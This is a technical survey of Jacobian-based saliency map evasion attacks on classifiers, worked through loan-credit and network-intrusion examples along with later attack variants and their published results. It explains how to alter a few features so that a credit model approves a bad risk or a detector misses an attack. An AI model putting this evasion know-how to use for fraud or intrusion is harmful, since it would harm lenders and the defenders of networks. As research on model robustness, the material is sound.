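# Jacobian-based saliency map attacks on tabular classifiers: size of change, number of features and evasion success

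## Tabular classifiers, evasion attacks and the two limits on the attacker

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes a few of an input's features so that a trained classifier assigns the input to a wrong class the attacker has chosen in advance. It uses the model's derivatives to select which features to change. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced it in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) for neural networks that classify handwritten digits. Researchers have since applied it to tabular classifiers, which classify rows of a table with named columns. A row might be a loan application or a network connection record.

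UCI's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), a dataset from a repository at the University of California, Irvine, holds 1,000 such rows. Each describes a loan applicant in 20 features and carries a label, good or bad credit risk. Eight of the entries for an invented applicant might look like this:

| Column | Value |
|---|---|
| Checking account | below 0 DM |
| Duration of loan | 36 months |
| Purpose | used car |
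| Credit amount | 6,000 |
| Savings | under 100 DM |
| Present employment | 1 to 4 years |
| Age | 29 |
| Housing | rent |

Suppose a classifier labels this applicant a bad risk. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the row but not the model. Here the aim is to change the output to "good", the target class, while the applicant remains as likely to default as before. The cost table that comes with the data assigns a cost of 5 to accepting a bad customer and 1 to refusing a good one, so this attacker is trying to cause the error with the higher cost. An untargeted attacker would accept any wrong class. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), this distinction disappears when there are only two classes, because there is only one wrong class.

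### Derivatives and the Jacobian

A classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. The derivative of a class score with respect to a feature is the rate at which the score changes when that feature moves slightly and all the others stay put. Take a toy loan model with two features, savings (s) and loan duration (d), both on a scale from 0 to 1:

good = 3s − d
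bad = 2d − s

An applicant with s = 0.3 and d = 0.6 scores 0.3 for "good" and 0.9 for "bad", so the model outputs "bad". The derivative of the "good" score with respect to savings is 3, which means that 0.1 more savings adds 0.3 to that score. The Jacobian is the full table of such derivatives, one for every pair of output and feature:

| | Savings | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 3 | −1 |
| Bad | −1 | 2 |

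An attacker can use the table to choose which features to change. Raising savings increases "good" and decreases "bad", closing the gap between them by 4 per unit. Cutting the duration closes it by 3 per unit. JSMA's saliency map is a formula that uses the table's columns to rank the features.

The derivatives are the same everywhere in the toy model, but in a neural network they vary from point to point, sometimes sharply. Papernot and colleagues trained a tiny network to compute the logical AND of two inputs, where any input below one half counts as 0. Moving the input from (1, 0.37) to (1, 0.43) raised the output from 0.11 to 0.95, an average slope of 14, although the right answer was 0 at both points. (They print the step as 0.05, but the points are 0.06 apart.) Close to (1, 0) the derivative is small, so a step of the same size changes the output little. An attack that takes several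 steps therefore has to recompute the Jacobian after each one.

To compute the Jacobian, the attacker must know the network's architecture and weights, but not its training data. Researchers call this a white-box setting. A network usually produces raw class scores, called logits, and then converts them into probabilities with the softmax function. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, lists versions of JSMA that differentiate the logits and others that differentiate the probabilities. This choice matters for later comparisons because the two can rank features differently. Probabilities must sum to 1, so in a two-class model an increase in one class's probability lowers the other's by the same amount, and the two rows of the Jacobian are exact negatives of each other. Logits don't have this constraint, as the toy table shows.

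### Step size and feature budget

Two settings limit the attacker. The step size, θ, is how much the attack changes a selected feature. The feature budget, γ (Υ in the original paper), is the largest share of features the attack may change.

For the toy applicant, a larger change to each feature can make up for changing fewer features, and vice versa. The gap between "bad" and "good" is 0.6. Suppose the attack may move each feature once, in whichever direction helps. With θ = 0.2, raising savings shifts the gap by 0.8, so one feature is enough. With θ = 0.1, the same move shifts it by only 0.4, so the attack also has to shorten the loan, for a total of 0.7. With θ = 0.05, both moves together shift it by 0.35, and the attack fails whatever its feature budget.

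Implementations may change the same feature more than once. In the original algorithm, a feature stays available until it reaches 0 or 1, so the attack can pick it again and move it by more than the step size θ in total. Anyone comparing two published step sizes should first check whether each implementation allows repeated changes.

The feature budget is a limit on what mathematicians call the L0 distance, the number of features that differ between the original row x and the altered row x′. Much of the literature uses a different limit, L∞, which is the largest change to any single feature:

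L0 = number of features i for which x′ᵢ ≠ xᵢ
L∞ = the largest value of |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| over all features i

Two standard attacks work under the L∞ limit. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every feature at once by the same small amount, each in the direction that increases the model's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this with smaller steps and, after each one, brings any feature that has exceeded the limit back within it. On a row of 60 columns, an L∞ limit of 0.05 lets the attacker change all 60 by up to a twentieth of their range, while an L0 limit of 2 lets the attacker change only two, but by up to their full range.

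L∞ came into use as a stand-in for what the human eye fails to notice, but nobody looks at a network record that way. In *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues therefore argue for L0 instead, because the practical question is how many features an attacker controls. Their case is reasonable, but changing only a few features can still alter a record substantially. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 studies by Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), gives the example of an applicant whose record describes a different borrower after one feature, employment status, goes from "employed" to "unemployed".

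### How a table differs from an image

The original attack worked on images of 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1 that the attacker could set independently. Very little of this applies to tabular data.

The columns are of mixed types. If loan duration runs from 0 to 60 months, a step of 0.1 is six months, which an applicant can ask for. If the number of existing loans runs from 0 to 4, the same step is 0.4 of a loan. Categorical features are even harder to handle. A neural network needs numbers, so practitioners replace each categorical feature with one-hot columns, exactly one of which is 1 while the rest are 0. The checking account feature in the German data has four categories and becomes four columns, which are 1, 0, 0, 0 for the applicant above. A step of 0.1 in one of them produces a row that no real applicant could have. A valid change of category has to switch one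 column off and another on, so changing this one feature means changing two columns.

This makes the feature budget ambiguous. Thirteen of the 20 German features are categorical, and giving every listed category its own column expands the row to 63 columns. A budget of 10% then means two features or six columns, depending on which the experimenter counts. Similarly, in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020), the 41 features of NSL-KDD, a public set of network connection records, become 123 model inputs. Even then there are far fewer inputs than in the digit images, so percentage budgets become small whole numbers. A 1% budget allows changes to seven of 784 pixels, but it is too small to allow a change to even one of 20 features.

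Columns also depend on one another. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a total debt column that must equal mortgage debt plus credit card debt, so an attacker who lowers either debt has to lower the total too. In network data, a UDP connection cannot carry the flags of TCP, a different protocol. An attack that ignores such rules may well fool the model with a row that no traffic could generate.

The attacker also cannot change some features. A loan applicant can request a smaller loan but cannot change their age, and Sheatsley and colleagues give round-trip time, the delay between a message and its reply, as a network feature outside the attacker's control. The usual solution is to remove these features from the search before the attack starts, which may leave fewer features than the budget allows the attacker to change.

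### Decision trees, forests and the need for a surrogate

Many tabular classifiers are decision trees or ensembles of trees rather than neural networks. A decision tree sends the row through a series of yes/no tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold, until it reaches an end point, or leaf, that holds the answer. For the applicant above, a small tree might first test whether the loan is shorter than 24 months. It is not, so the next test is whether the checking account is below zero. It is, so the row reaches a leaf labelled "bad". A random forest runs the row through many different trees and takes their vote. Boosted trees, another common kind, add up the values in the leaves the row reaches and convert the sum into a probability (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024, *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*).

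Shortening the loan from 36 months to 30, or even to 25, leaves the row on the same path, so the output does not change. At 23 months the row goes left at the first test and may get a different answer. The output is a step function, so its derivative is zero on every step and does not exist at the edges. Adding up many trees only makes more steps. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, give this as the reason why gradient-based attacks do not apply to such models. JSMA cannot use a saliency map to rank a forest's features because the Jacobian is all zeros.

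JSMA can therefore attack a forest only indirectly. The attacker trains a neural network, called the surrogate, on the same task, crafts altered rows against it, and submits them to the forest. An example transfers if it fools the second model too. Most experiments test transfer between models that the researchers trained themselves. A full black-box attack is harder because the attacker sees only the predictions of someone else's model and must use them to label training data for the surrogate. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, did this with 800 queries each to classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, which then misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the crafted inputs.

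A forest that withstands transferred examples can still be vulnerable to attacks that work on trees directly. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) used an exact solver to find the nearest row that changes the output, along with a faster approximate method. They found boosted trees and random forests extremely easy to evade on a digit recognition task. Zhang and colleagues later cut the time to find one example on a large boosted model from 375 seconds with the exact solver to 0.237 seconds, but the largest change to any one feature was about twice the minimum.

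### Measuring success

Write f for the surrogate, g for the other model, t for the target class and x′ for the altered version of a row x. The experimenter attacks a set of rows that do not already belong to the target class or receive it from f. The two basic measures are then:

White-box success rate = (rows with f(x′) = t) ÷ (all attacked rows)

Transfer rate = (rows with f(x′) = t and g(x′) = t) ÷ (rows with f(x′) = t)

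The white-box success rate is a share of all attempts, while the transfer rate is a share of only those that fooled the surrogate, so the two are not directly comparable. Suppose an attacker tries 200 rows under tight limits and 50 of them fool the surrogate network, a white-box success rate of 25%. If 45 of those 50 also fool the forest, the transfer rate is 90%. The forest looks more fragile than the network, but only 45 of the 200 attempts fooled both models. With looser limits, all 200 might fool the surrogate and 80 of them the forest. The transfer rate then drops to 40%, even though the number of attempts that fool both models rises from 45 to 80. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempts that fool both models (22.5% under the tight limits and 40% under the looser ones), which is closer to what a defender wants to know.

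Published definitions also differ. Dyrmishi and colleagues count only examples that fooled the surrogate, as above. Sheatsley and colleagues divide by the same number, but the numerator of their printed formula counts every altered row that the second model assigns to the target class, whether or not it fooled the surrogate. Taken literally, this can exceed 100%. If 40 rows fool the surrogate and 50 fool the second model, the result is 125%. The formula in Papernot and colleagues' 2016 paper counts the rows on which the second model's prediction changes. It therefore includes rows that did not fool the surrogate, but leaves out rows that the second model misclassified in the same way before and after they were altered. Nearly every example fooled the surrogate in their experiments, so counting only those that did would hardly have changed the result.

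Some studies report neither rate and instead give the fall in accuracy or F1 score. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks that the model catches. It equals 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of attacks caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of attacks missed. Suppose a detector is tested on 100 attacks and 900 harmless connections, catches 90 of the attacks and raises 10 false alarms. Its accuracy is 98% and its F1 score is 0.90. If an attacker alters the 90 detected attacks and 45 of them then evade detection, the success rate is 50%. F1 falls by 0.32 to 0.58, and accuracy falls by 4.5 percentage points. With 1,900 harmless connections instead of 900, the same 45 evasions would lower accuracy by only 2.25 points.

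## The original attack on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues defined JSMA and its two settings, θ and Υ, in a paper at the 2016 IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy. They tested the attack on MNIST, a public set of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their network, a version of an early digit-reading design called LeNet, returned a probability for each of the ten digits and labelled 99.41% of the test images correctly.

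### The algorithm

The attacker supplies an input, a target class, a step size and a feature budget. The attack then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current input.
2. Use the saliency map to score every pair of features still available, and select the pair with the highest score.
3. Change both features by θ.
4. Remove either feature from the search if it has reached 0 or 1.
5. Stop if the network now outputs the target class, if the number of iterations has reached its cap, or if no features are left. Otherwise, return to step 1.

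In step 1, the attacker computes the Jacobian, which contains the derivatives of the class scores with respect to the inputs, by applying the chain rule layer by layer from the inputs to the scores. Training uses derivatives of the network's error with respect to its weights instead.

For step 2, write Zⱼ for the score of class j and t for the target class. Each feature i then has two numbers:

aᵢ = ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ
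bᵢ = the sum of ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ over all classes j other than t

The first is the rate at which the target's score rises when the feature increases, and the second is the same rate for all the other classes combined. An attacker who plans to increase features wants a to be positive and b to be negative. The saliency map for increasing features is therefore:

S⁺(i) = 0 if aᵢ < 0 or bᵢ > 0
S⁺(i) = aᵢ × |bᵢ| otherwise

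The map for decreasing features reverses the conditions:

S⁻(i) = 0 if aᵢ > 0 or bᵢ < 0
S⁻(i) = |aᵢ| × bᵢ otherwise

In the toy loan model, with "good" as the target, savings have a = 3 and b = −1, so S⁺ is 3 and S⁻ is 0. Loan duration has a = −1 and b = 2, so S⁺ is 0 and S⁻ is 2. An attack with a positive θ can only raise savings, and one with a negative θ can only shorten the loan. The original algorithm uses only one direction per run, although some later versions combine both.

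The search is greedy, taking the best available pair at each iteration and never reversing a change, even if later changes make it unnecessary. The number of features it changes is therefore an upper limit on how many the attacker needs, and sometimes a loose one. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built a slower attack that starts with every pixel available and removes those that matter least. It reached the target digit with 16 changed pixels on average, while two versions of JSMA needed 45 and 56 on the same network.

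### Why the attack searches for pairs

The formulas above score one feature at a time. Papernot and colleagues found that very few pixels meet both conditions alone, and *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) likewise calls the single-feature maps "overly strict". The solution is to add up the derivatives of two features and apply the conditions to the sums. Papernot and colleagues illustrate this with two pixels:

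| | a (target class) | b (other classes) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 5 | 0.1 | 0, because b is positive |
| Second pixel | −0.5 | −6 | 0, because a is negative |
| Both together | 4.5 | −5.9 | 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55 |

The first pixel greatly raises the target's score but fails on its own because it also slightly raises the other classes' scores. The second greatly lowers the other classes' scores but fails because it also slightly lowers the target's. The attack can use the two together because each makes up for the other's flaw.

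The pair search seems to matter a good deal in practice. Carlini and Wagner write that JSMA's success "falls off dramatically" without it, though they give no figure. Groups of three or more would relax the conditions further, but the number of combinations grows quickly. An image of 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs, and the attack has to score them again at every iteration. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) write in *FastJSMA* that the computation grows with the square of the number of features times the number of classes, which makes the original attack impractical on large photographs. Tables rarely have this problem. For example, the 123 model inputs of NSL-KDD form only 7,503 pairs.

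### Logits or probabilities

Papernot and colleagues write their formulas using the network's output probabilities, but in their experiments they computed the derivatives from the logits, the outputs of the layer before the softmax. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* labels the logit version Z and the probability version F. Using probabilities makes the saliency map formula much simpler.

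Because the probabilities sum to 1, whatever the target gains when a feature moves, the other classes together lose:

aᵢ + bᵢ = 0, so bᵢ = −aᵢ

If aᵢ is positive, bᵢ is always negative, so the second condition has no effect. The score becomes aᵢ × |−aᵢ| = aᵢ², the square of a single derivative. For a pair of features p and q, it is (aₚ + a_q)². As long as at least two features have positive derivatives, the best pair is the two with the largest derivatives, so ranking single features finds the same pair as searching all pairs. The pair search is useful only with logits. The numbers in the two-pixel example must be logit derivatives, because 5 and 0.1 do not cancel out.

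Papernot and colleagues chose logits because the softmax produces extreme derivative values, which made their saliency maps less accurate. A formula from Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, shows what else the softmax does. Write Fⱼ for the probability of class j. Then:

∂ log Fₜ/∂xᵢ = (1 − Fₜ) × ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ − the sum of Fⱼ × ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ over all j other than t

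The softmax weights each competing class by its current probability, so a class with almost no chance of being the output has almost no effect on the saliency map. The logit map gives every competing class the same weight. Carlini and Wagner point out the drawback of equal weights. If changing a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, the logit version does not select the pixel, even though the least likely class had almost no chance of being the output.

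Many tabular classifiers have only two classes, and for them the comparison is easier. If o is the other class, the formula reduces to:

∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ = Fₜ × (1 − Fₜ) × (∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ − ∂Zₒ/∂xᵢ)

The factor Fₜ × (1 − Fₜ) is the same for every feature, so the probability version ranks features by how fast they close the gap between the two logits. Suppose the toy loan model had a third feature, income, which raised "good" by 5 per unit and "bad" by 0.5. Income would close the gap by 4.5 per unit, compared with 4 for savings, so the probability version would rank income first. The logit version would give income a score of zero because income also raises "bad". The logit version could select income only when paired with a feature that lowers "bad" by more than income raises it.

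Adding the same amount to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it can change the logit map if the amount varies with the input. Two networks can therefore return identical probabilities for every applicant and still have different logit maps.

The probability version of JSMA can fail when the network is almost certain of its answer, because Fₜ × (1 − Fₜ) can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero and the saliency map is all zeros. Carlini and Wagner observed this failure on networks trained with defensive distillation, which made the logits roughly a hundred times larger. Their own attack found an adversarial example for every image on these networks. A very low success rate with the probability version may therefore be due to rounding rather than a robust model.

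When Carlini and Wagner set no limit on the number of pixels, the attack changed fewer with probabilities on MNIST and fewer with logits on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. On MNIST, it changed an average of 56 pixels with logits and 45 with probabilities. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 58 with logits and 110 with probabilities. For the hardest target class of each image, the figures were 180 with logits and 100 with probabilities on MNIST, and 150 with logits and 240 with probabilities on CIFAR-10.

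It isn't always clear which version a study used. Gao and colleagues, for example, write the map with probabilities when they describe the original attack. Software also differs. In the GitHub discussion *Some question about computing the adversarial saliency map in JSMA attack*, someone replying to a user working on intrusion detection notes that the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox code seems to leave out the derivatives of the other classes. This omission does no harm with probabilities, since b contains no information that a lacks, but with logits the code would be ranking features by half of the formula.

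### Results on MNIST

Papernot and colleagues began with one image of each digit and tried to turn it into each of the other nine digits. They used θ = +1, which brightens pixels, and set no limit on the number of pixels changed. All 90 attempts succeeded, as did all 90 with θ = −1, which darkens pixels.

The main test used 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets, with nine attacks on each image, one for each wrong digit. All 270,000 attempts used θ = +1 and Υ = 14.5%. The attack reached the target digit in 97.10% of them, and the successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784. The success rate was nearly the same on all three sets (between 97.05% and 97.19%), so images the network had seen in training were no harder to attack than new ones.

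They settled on these values after trying others. Raising the feature budget above 14.5% did not significantly increase success, and a θ below +1 made the attack change more pixels. A step of +1 takes any pixel to full brightness at once, so each selected pixel leaves the search immediately, which also speeds up the attack.

Papernot and colleagues report that the attack changed 4.44% of the pixels on average over all attempts, including failures, but this doesn't fit their other figures. Their cap limits a failed attempt to 112 pixels, or 14.29%. If the 97.10% of attempts that succeeded changed 4.02% on average and the 2.90% that failed all reached the cap, the overall average would be 4.32%. An average of 4.44% would require the failed attempts to change 18.5% of the pixels on average, which exceeds the cap. The discrepancy is only about one pixel per attempt and doesn't affect their conclusions.

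Darkening pixels worked less well, succeeding in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts with an average change of 3.62%. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing pixels leaves the network with less information to misread. A simpler explanation may be that most pixels in a digit image are background and already at 0, so few can be darkened.

Darkening changed an average of 3.62% of pixels, compared with 4.02% for brightening, even though Papernot and colleagues say that a negative θ increased the number of pixels changed. Both statements can be true because the averages cover only successful attempts, so when more attempts fail, the difficult images drop out of the average. If every failed attempt at darkening had used the full 112 pixels, the average over all attempts would be about 7.4%. Feature counts from two attacks are comparable only if their success rates are similar.

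The 97% figure also depends heavily on the network. Combey and colleagues repeated the test with the same step size and cap on a LeNet they had trained themselves. On 9,949 test images, JSMA succeeded in 87.34% of attempts and changed 44.63 pixels on average, so it failed more than four times as often as in the original test. They attribute the difference to their network's higher accuracy, and the success rate did return to 96.7% on 1,000 images with a second, less accurate network. But the first network's test accuracy, 99.49%, was only 0.08 points above the original's, so test accuracy is a poor guide to how easily JSMA will fool a model. Their training accuracies differed more, at 99.98% for the first network and 98.93% for the original, so how closely a network fits its training data may matter more.

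Training on adversarial examples made the attack harder but did not stop it. When Papernot and colleagues added 18,000 of them to the training set, the success rate fell by 7.2% and the average number of changed pixels rose by 37.5%. When Combey and colleagues added 20,000, JSMA's success rate fell from 87.34% to 77.94%.

Papernot and colleagues also wanted the altered images to remain readable, so they surveyed 349 people online. Participants identified 95.3% of unaltered digits correctly, 90% of those with up to 14.29% of the pixels changed, and only 71% of those with more changed. Step size mattered less, and people read the altered digits about as well as the originals when θ was between −0.7 and +0.7. There was therefore some justification for a budget of 14.5% for digits, since most stayed legible and nearly all attempts succeeded.

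### Measuring how hard a change is

Images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy to turn into other digits, while images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard. As targets, 0, 8 and 9 were easy to reach, and 1 and 7 were very hard. The pairs of digits that required changing the most pixels also had the lowest success rates, because more of their attempts hit the cap.

To combine the two results in one number, Papernot and colleagues defined the hardness of moving from a source class s to a target class t. It is the average share of pixels changed, ε, integrated over the success rate, τ:

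H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ

In practice, they ran the attack under nine feature budgets, from 0.3% to 38.3%, with 9,000 attempts at each. Every budget gives one success rate and one average change. The integral is then approximately the area under the line through these nine points:

H(s, t) ≈ the sum over k = 1 to 8 of (τₖ₊₁ − τₖ) × (εₖ + εₖ₊₁) ÷ 2

In an invented example with three budgets, the success rates for one pair of classes are 20%, 60% and 100%, and the average changes are 1%, 2% and 4% of the features. The hardness is 0.4 × 1.5% + 0.4 × 3% = 1.8%. Unlike a single average, a measure that uses several budgets takes into account how quickly success rises as the budget grows.

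The formula can be misleading when many attempts fail at every budget. Suppose a second pair of classes has the same average changes but success rates of only 2%, 6% and 10%. Its hardness is 0.04 × 1.5% + 0.04 × 3% = 0.18%, so it looks ten times easier than the first pair, although 90% of the attempts never succeed. This happens because the integral covers only success rates up to the highest one reached. The limitation matters little on MNIST, where nearly all attempts succeed under a large enough budget, but it could reverse the ranking on a table where the attacker can change only some of the columns.

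Computing hardness requires thousands of attacks. Papernot and colleagues therefore proposed a quick estimate, the adversarial distance, which needs only the first saliency map. It is 1 minus the share of features (or, in their experiments, pairs of features) with a score above zero. A value close to 1 means that few useful changes are available to the attack. Averaged over 1,000 images, the estimates showed a pattern similar to the hardness values.

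### The iteration cap on short tables

The attack changes two features per iteration, so Papernot and colleagues converted the feature budget into a maximum number of iterations. For M features and a budget of Υ percent:

maximum iterations = MΥ ÷ 200, rounded down to a whole number

For MNIST, the formula gives 784 × 14.5 ÷ 200 = 56.84, which rounds down to 56 iterations and 112 pixels. Rounding down removes less than one iteration, but on a table with few columns that can be the whole attack. With 10 columns and a budget of 10%, the formula gives 0.5, which rounds down to zero. The attack then runs no iterations, and the experimenter records a success rate of 0% regardless of the model.

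Two widely used code libraries round in opposite directions. CleverHans, which Combey and colleagues used for their tests, rounds down like the original. Torchattacks rounds up, so the attack can exceed its budget:

| Columns | Budget | MΥ ÷ 200 | Features changed at most, rounding down | Features changed at most, rounding up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.5 | 0 | 2 (20%) |
| 20 | 10% | 1 | 2 (10%) | 2 (10%) |
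| 63 | 10% | 3.15 | 6 (9.5%) | 8 (12.7%) |
| 128 | 10% | 6.4 | 12 (9.4%) | 14 (10.9%) |
| 784 | 14.5% | 56.84 | 112 (14.3%) | 114 (14.5%) |

When the formula rounds down, the smallest budget that allows any change is 200 ÷ M percent, which is 20% for 10 columns and about 1.6% for 123.

The budgets printed in the original paper may also be rounded. The nine budgets in the hardness experiment match 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 100 and 150 iterations, expressed as percentages with one decimal place. Entering the printed 5.1% into the formula gives 19.99, which rounds down to 19 iterations instead of 20. The printed 10.2% and 25.5% also give one iteration too few. For tabular data, reporting the number of features the attack may change is safer than reporting a percentage.

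The cap also counts steps rather than distinct features. The two counts are the same when θ = 1, but with a smaller θ the original algorithm can change the same feature repeatedly, and each change counts toward the cap. CleverHans and Torchattacks remove a feature after its first change, whatever the step size, so a feature normally moves by at most θ in total.

Both libraries score all pairs of features and choose the pair with the highest score. If no pair meets the conditions, every score is zero, and the code normally selects the first pair in the list, which is the first feature paired with itself. It then changes that feature by twice the step size. This is harmless in a digit image, where the first feature is a background pixel in the corner, but not in tabular data such as the German credit data, where the first feature is the applicant's checking account.

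CleverHans also accepts a negative θ, which is supposed to decrease features. Its code uses the decreasing map to choose features but then subtracts the negative θ, which raises their values. Anyone testing decreases should compare a few rows before and after the attack to confirm that the values went down.

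## Three later versions of the attack and how they choose features

Plain JSMA needs a target class and a direction of change before it starts. Rey Wiyatno and Anqi Xu removed both requirements in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*. Combey and colleagues kept the target and changed how features are scored. Their Weighted JSMA uses the current class probabilities, and their Taylor JSMA also considers how far each feature can still move. The published comparisons are all on images and date from before 2025.

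### Maximal JSMA

Maximal JSMA is untargeted. At each iteration it considers every pair of available features, p and q, with every class t, including the true class. For each combination it computes:

α = ∂Fₜ/∂xₚ + ∂Fₜ/∂x_q
β = the same sum for all classes other than t combined

Maximal JSMA then selects the combination with the largest −α × β. It only requires α and β to have opposite signs, whereas plain JSMA with a positive step requires α to be positive and β to be negative. The attack moves both features by θ in the direction that makes t more likely if t is a wrong class, or less likely if t is the true class.

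When computed from probabilities, the score again reduces to α², so the attack picks the pair of features that changes any one class's probability fastest, up or down. In the version that uses logits, the opposite-sign rule can still exclude useful features, such as income in the toy loan model.

Since the direction can change between iterations, the attack could keep raising and lowering the same feature forever. To prevent this, it records each feature's last direction and removes the feature from the search if the direction reverses.

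Besides the step size θ, Maximal JSMA has a limit, ε, on how far a feature may move from its original value in total:

max(0, xᵢ − ε) ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ min(1, xᵢ + ε)

With θ = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, a feature that starts at 0.3 can rise to 0.8 in five steps or fall to 0 in three. With ε = 1, the limit has no effect. The pseudocode in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a later review (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), removes a feature from the search only when it reaches 0 or 1 or reverses direction. The attack could therefore keep selecting a pair that has reached its ε limit and can no longer move. Removing features at their ε limit as well would prevent this.

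Wiyatno and Xu tested the attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. They set no cap on the number of features:

| Dataset | Success, θ = 1 and ε = 1 | Features changed | Success, θ = 0.1 and ε = 0.5 | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 14.9 | 98.2% | 31.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.9% | 18.7 | 99.5% | 30.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% | 17.4 | 98.4% | 23.3 |

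With the smaller settings, the attack had to change between 1.3 and 2.1 times as many features, but the Euclidean distance between the altered and original images fell from 3.04 to 1.71 on MNIST and from 2.16 to 0.54 on CIFAR-10. The test changed both settings together, so it can't separate their effects.

It is less clear whether Maximal JSMA beats plain JSMA. Wiyatno and Xu gave plain JSMA the easiest target class for each image. They also ran both attacks on networks that they had retrained on the output probabilities of the original ones, and report these average feature counts for θ = 1:

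| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, probabilities | 17.9 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Maximal, probabilities | 14.1 | 18.8 | 19.1 |
| Plain, logits | 52.0 | 45.1 | 42.2 |
| Maximal, logits | 15.3 | 22.0 | 25.7 |

Plain JSMA only increased feature values in these runs, and every success rate was at least 99.9%. With probabilities, Maximal JSMA changed fewer features on MNIST but more on the other two datasets. It had a clear advantage only with logits.

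The 2019 review reports a much larger advantage for Maximal JSMA. It repeats the 2018 figures for that attack on the original networks, but lists 34.8, 93.1 and 34.7 features for plain JSMA with probabilities, which is two to five times as many. The 2018 paper describes the counts for the two attacks as similar. The discrepancy may arise because the review averaged plain JSMA over all target classes, although its text says that it used the easiest one. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the larger advantage is doubtful.

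### Weighted and Taylor JSMA

Combey and colleagues designed Weighted JSMA to correct the logit map's equal weighting of competing classes. It multiplies each competing class's derivative by that class's probability:

Aᵢ = ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ
Bᵢ = the sum of Fⱼ × ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ over all classes j other than t

S_W(i) = 0 if Aᵢ < 0 or Bᵢ > 0
S_W(i) = Aᵢ × |Bᵢ| otherwise

The weights come from the softmax formula in the previous section, which in this notation is ∂ log Fₜ/∂xᵢ = (1 − Fₜ) × Aᵢ − Bᵢ. If A is positive and B is negative, the derivative is positive, so a small increase in the selected feature makes the target more likely. Plain JSMA does not guarantee this, because it can select a feature that raises the current class's logit faster than the target's if the feature also lowers the logits of enough irrelevant classes.

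Taylor JSMA also multiplies every derivative by the room the feature has left to increase, 1 − xᵢ. This factor enters both A and B, so the score for a single feature contains its square:

S_T(i) = 0 if Aᵢ < 0 or Bᵢ > 0
S_T(i) = (1 − xᵢ)² × Aᵢ × |Bᵢ| otherwise

A feature halfway up its range keeps a quarter of its weighted score. An attack that decreases features uses xᵢ instead of 1 − xᵢ. Both versions normally search pairs of features, as plain JSMA does.

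In a small invented case, the three scores each favour a different feature. Suppose a loan model has three outputs, with current probabilities of 0.2 for "approve", 0.7 for "refuse" and 0.1 for "refer to a loan officer". The target is "approve":

| Feature | Value | Derivative of "approve" | Derivative of "refuse" | Derivative of "refer" | Plain | Weighted | Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
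| Income | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | −6 | **12** | 1.2 | 0.30 |
| Savings | 0.8 | 2 | −3 | 0 | 6 | **4.2** | 0.17 |
| Deposit | 0.1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2.8 | **2.27** |

Plain JSMA selects income because it sharply lowers "refer", an output that was already unlikely. Weighted JSMA selects savings, which has the greatest effect on "refuse". Taylor JSMA selects the deposit because savings can rise by only another 0.2.

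The best choice depends on the step size. With θ = 1, the selected feature goes to its maximum. If the derivatives stay constant, raising the deposit then closes the gap between "refuse" and "approve" by 3.6, while raising income or savings closes it by 1.0. With θ = 0.1, raising savings closes the gap by 0.5, the deposit by 0.4 and income by 0.2, so Weighted JSMA makes the better choice. The Taylor factor is designed for features that move all the way to their maximum, as in Combey and colleagues' experiments with θ = 1. Their algorithm moves each feature only once, so for small steps the smaller of θ and 1 − xᵢ would be a more accurate factor.

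### Image results

Combey and colleagues compared the attacks with θ = 1 and a cap of 112 features per image. This is 14.5% of the pixels on MNIST and 3.7% of the 3,072 colour values on CIFAR-10. The results on correctly classified test images were:

| Attack | MNIST success | Features changed | CIFAR-10 success | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 87.34% | 44.63 | 84.91% | 46.13 |
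| Weighted | 96.98% | 38.10 | 94.99% | 38.82 |
| Taylor | 98.68% | 35.50 | 96.96% | 37.45 |

The feature counts probably understate the improvement because they cover only successful attempts. On the less accurate MNIST network, both newer versions exceeded 99.5% success, compared with 96.7% for plain JSMA. About 85% of the gain in success on each dataset came from the probability weights, and the rest came from the Taylor factor.

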